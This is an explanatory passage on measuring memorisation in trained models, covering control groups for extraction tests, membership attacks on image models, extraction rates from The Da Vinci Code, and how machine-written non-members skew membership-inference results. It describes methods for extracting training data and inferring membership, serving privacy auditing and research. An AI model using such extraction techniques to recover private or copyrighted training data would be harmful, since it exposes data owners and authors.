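Tests on short passages need a control group, as tests for near-copies in tables do, because a model can complete a common phrase without having memorised it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (July 2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data with 5,000 from articles written after the data's cutoff date. With greedy decoding and ten-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages, but the false positive rate estimated from the newer passages was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was not evidence of memorisation. With 50-token suffixes, the model completed 0.74% of the training passages and only one of the newer ones, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

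The control group also reveals when the output comes from the prompt rather than from memorized training data. If the prompt is "Repeat after me" followed by the passage, a capable model reproduces training and non-training text equally often. A subtler method searches for an unusual prompt, shorter than the target text, that makes the model output that text. This worked on Llama 2 13B for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained.

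This comparison is fair only if the newer passages are as predictable as the old ones. Wikipedia articles from 2024 may cover less familiar subjects, which would make the false positive rate too low and the estimate of memorisation too high. The researchers accept that a perfect match is often impossible.

### Detectable but not reproducible

An extraction attacker has part of a training record or none of it and wants the rest, whereas a membership attacker already has the whole record. Training can make a record slightly more probable under the model, which may be enough to detect membership but not enough for the record to appear in the output.

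Kowalczuk and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on the same image models. Their membership attack compares the probabilities the model assigns to a picture's tokens with and without the correct class label. It needs access to those probabilities, so it is not a no-box attack.

| Model | Members found at 1% false positives | Training images extracted |
|---|---|---|
| VAR-d30 | 94.6% | 698 |
| RAR-XXL | 49.8% | 36 |
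| VAR-d24 | 25.4% | 0 |
| MAR-H | 3.4% | 5 |

VAR-d24 is a smaller version of VAR-d30. An attacker could identify a quarter of its training images as members of the training set, but the researchers could not extract any. The 698 images extracted from VAR-d30 are only about one in 1,800 of its training images. However, the researchers tried just 5,000 candidates and would probably have extracted more if they had tried every training image.

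The July 2026 paper by Cooper and colleagues measures the same gap in a single book, Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*. To find out how probable an unmemorised passage can be, they took a newer Brown novel, removed its quotations from older works, and found the most probable 50-token suffix that remained. For Llama 3.1 70B, this gave a threshold of about 10⁻²¹. The researchers count suffixes above the threshold as memorised, and these covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But a suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take some 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce with 95% confidence. Only 12.3% of the book was obtainable word for word within 100,000 attempts, or 18.7% with up to five edits allowed.

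The threshold depends on one passage in one comparison book, so a suffix just above it is weak evidence. Raising the threshold by a factor of 100,000 still leaves 55.6% of the book above it, so the main result is fairly secure. All of this evidence could help a publisher prove that a model was trained on a book, but the 12.3% is the relevant figure for someone worried about readers getting the book for free.

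A low extraction rate is therefore poor evidence of privacy against someone like the insurer, who only needs to establish membership.

### Machine-written non-members

Suitable non-members (texts the model did not train on) are often hard to find for a large language model, because it may have trained on much of the web and newer text differs from older text. Some researchers have used machine-written text instead, since the model can't have trained on text that did not yet exist. Naseh and Mireshghallah found in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (January 2025) that using machine-written text can reverse the result.

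The attacks targeted GPT-Neo 2.7B, an older open model with known training data. In the first test, the non-members were human-written Wikipedia passages outside that data. The second test kept the same members but used machine-written non-members, which another language model produced by continuing the first 30 tokens of each human-written passage. An attack that treats a low prediction error as a sign of membership had an AUC of 0.66 with the human-written passages. Its AUC fell to 0.20 with passages written by Llama 3.1 and to 0.39 with those written by GPT-3.5.

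An AUC of 0.20 means that in 80% of pairs, the machine-written passage looked more like training data than the true member did. Language models write by choosing probable words, and these attacks use high probability as a sign of membership. The effect was strongest when GPT-Neo wrote the passages itself, where one attack's AUC fell to 0.02, but it also occurred with text from other models.

One attack, which divides the prediction error by the passage's size after zlib compression, did not fall below an AUC of 0.5 and reached 0.96 on Wikipedia when Llama 2 wrote the non-members. Naseh and Mireshghallah describe this attack as more robust. However, no attack exceeded 0.79 on either of their data sets when people had written the non-members. Since the members had not changed, the higher figure probably also comes from differences between human and machine writing. A misleadingly high AUC may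 be more dangerous than a misleadingly low one, because an auditor would notice an AUC of 0.20 but could easily mistake 0.96 for a severe leak.

In *GenAI Confessions* (2025), the members of the training set are 74 pictures that Stable Diffusion appears to have memorised. The non-members are pictures that another generator, DALL-E 2, made from the same captions. A test on these sets could therefore succeed partly by distinguishing original pictures from generated ones.

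If an auditor of a synthetic table has no holdout set and decides to generate one, the worst source would be the generator that produced the table. Its records follow the same distribution as the published table, so any attack that measures closeness to that table would classify them as training members.
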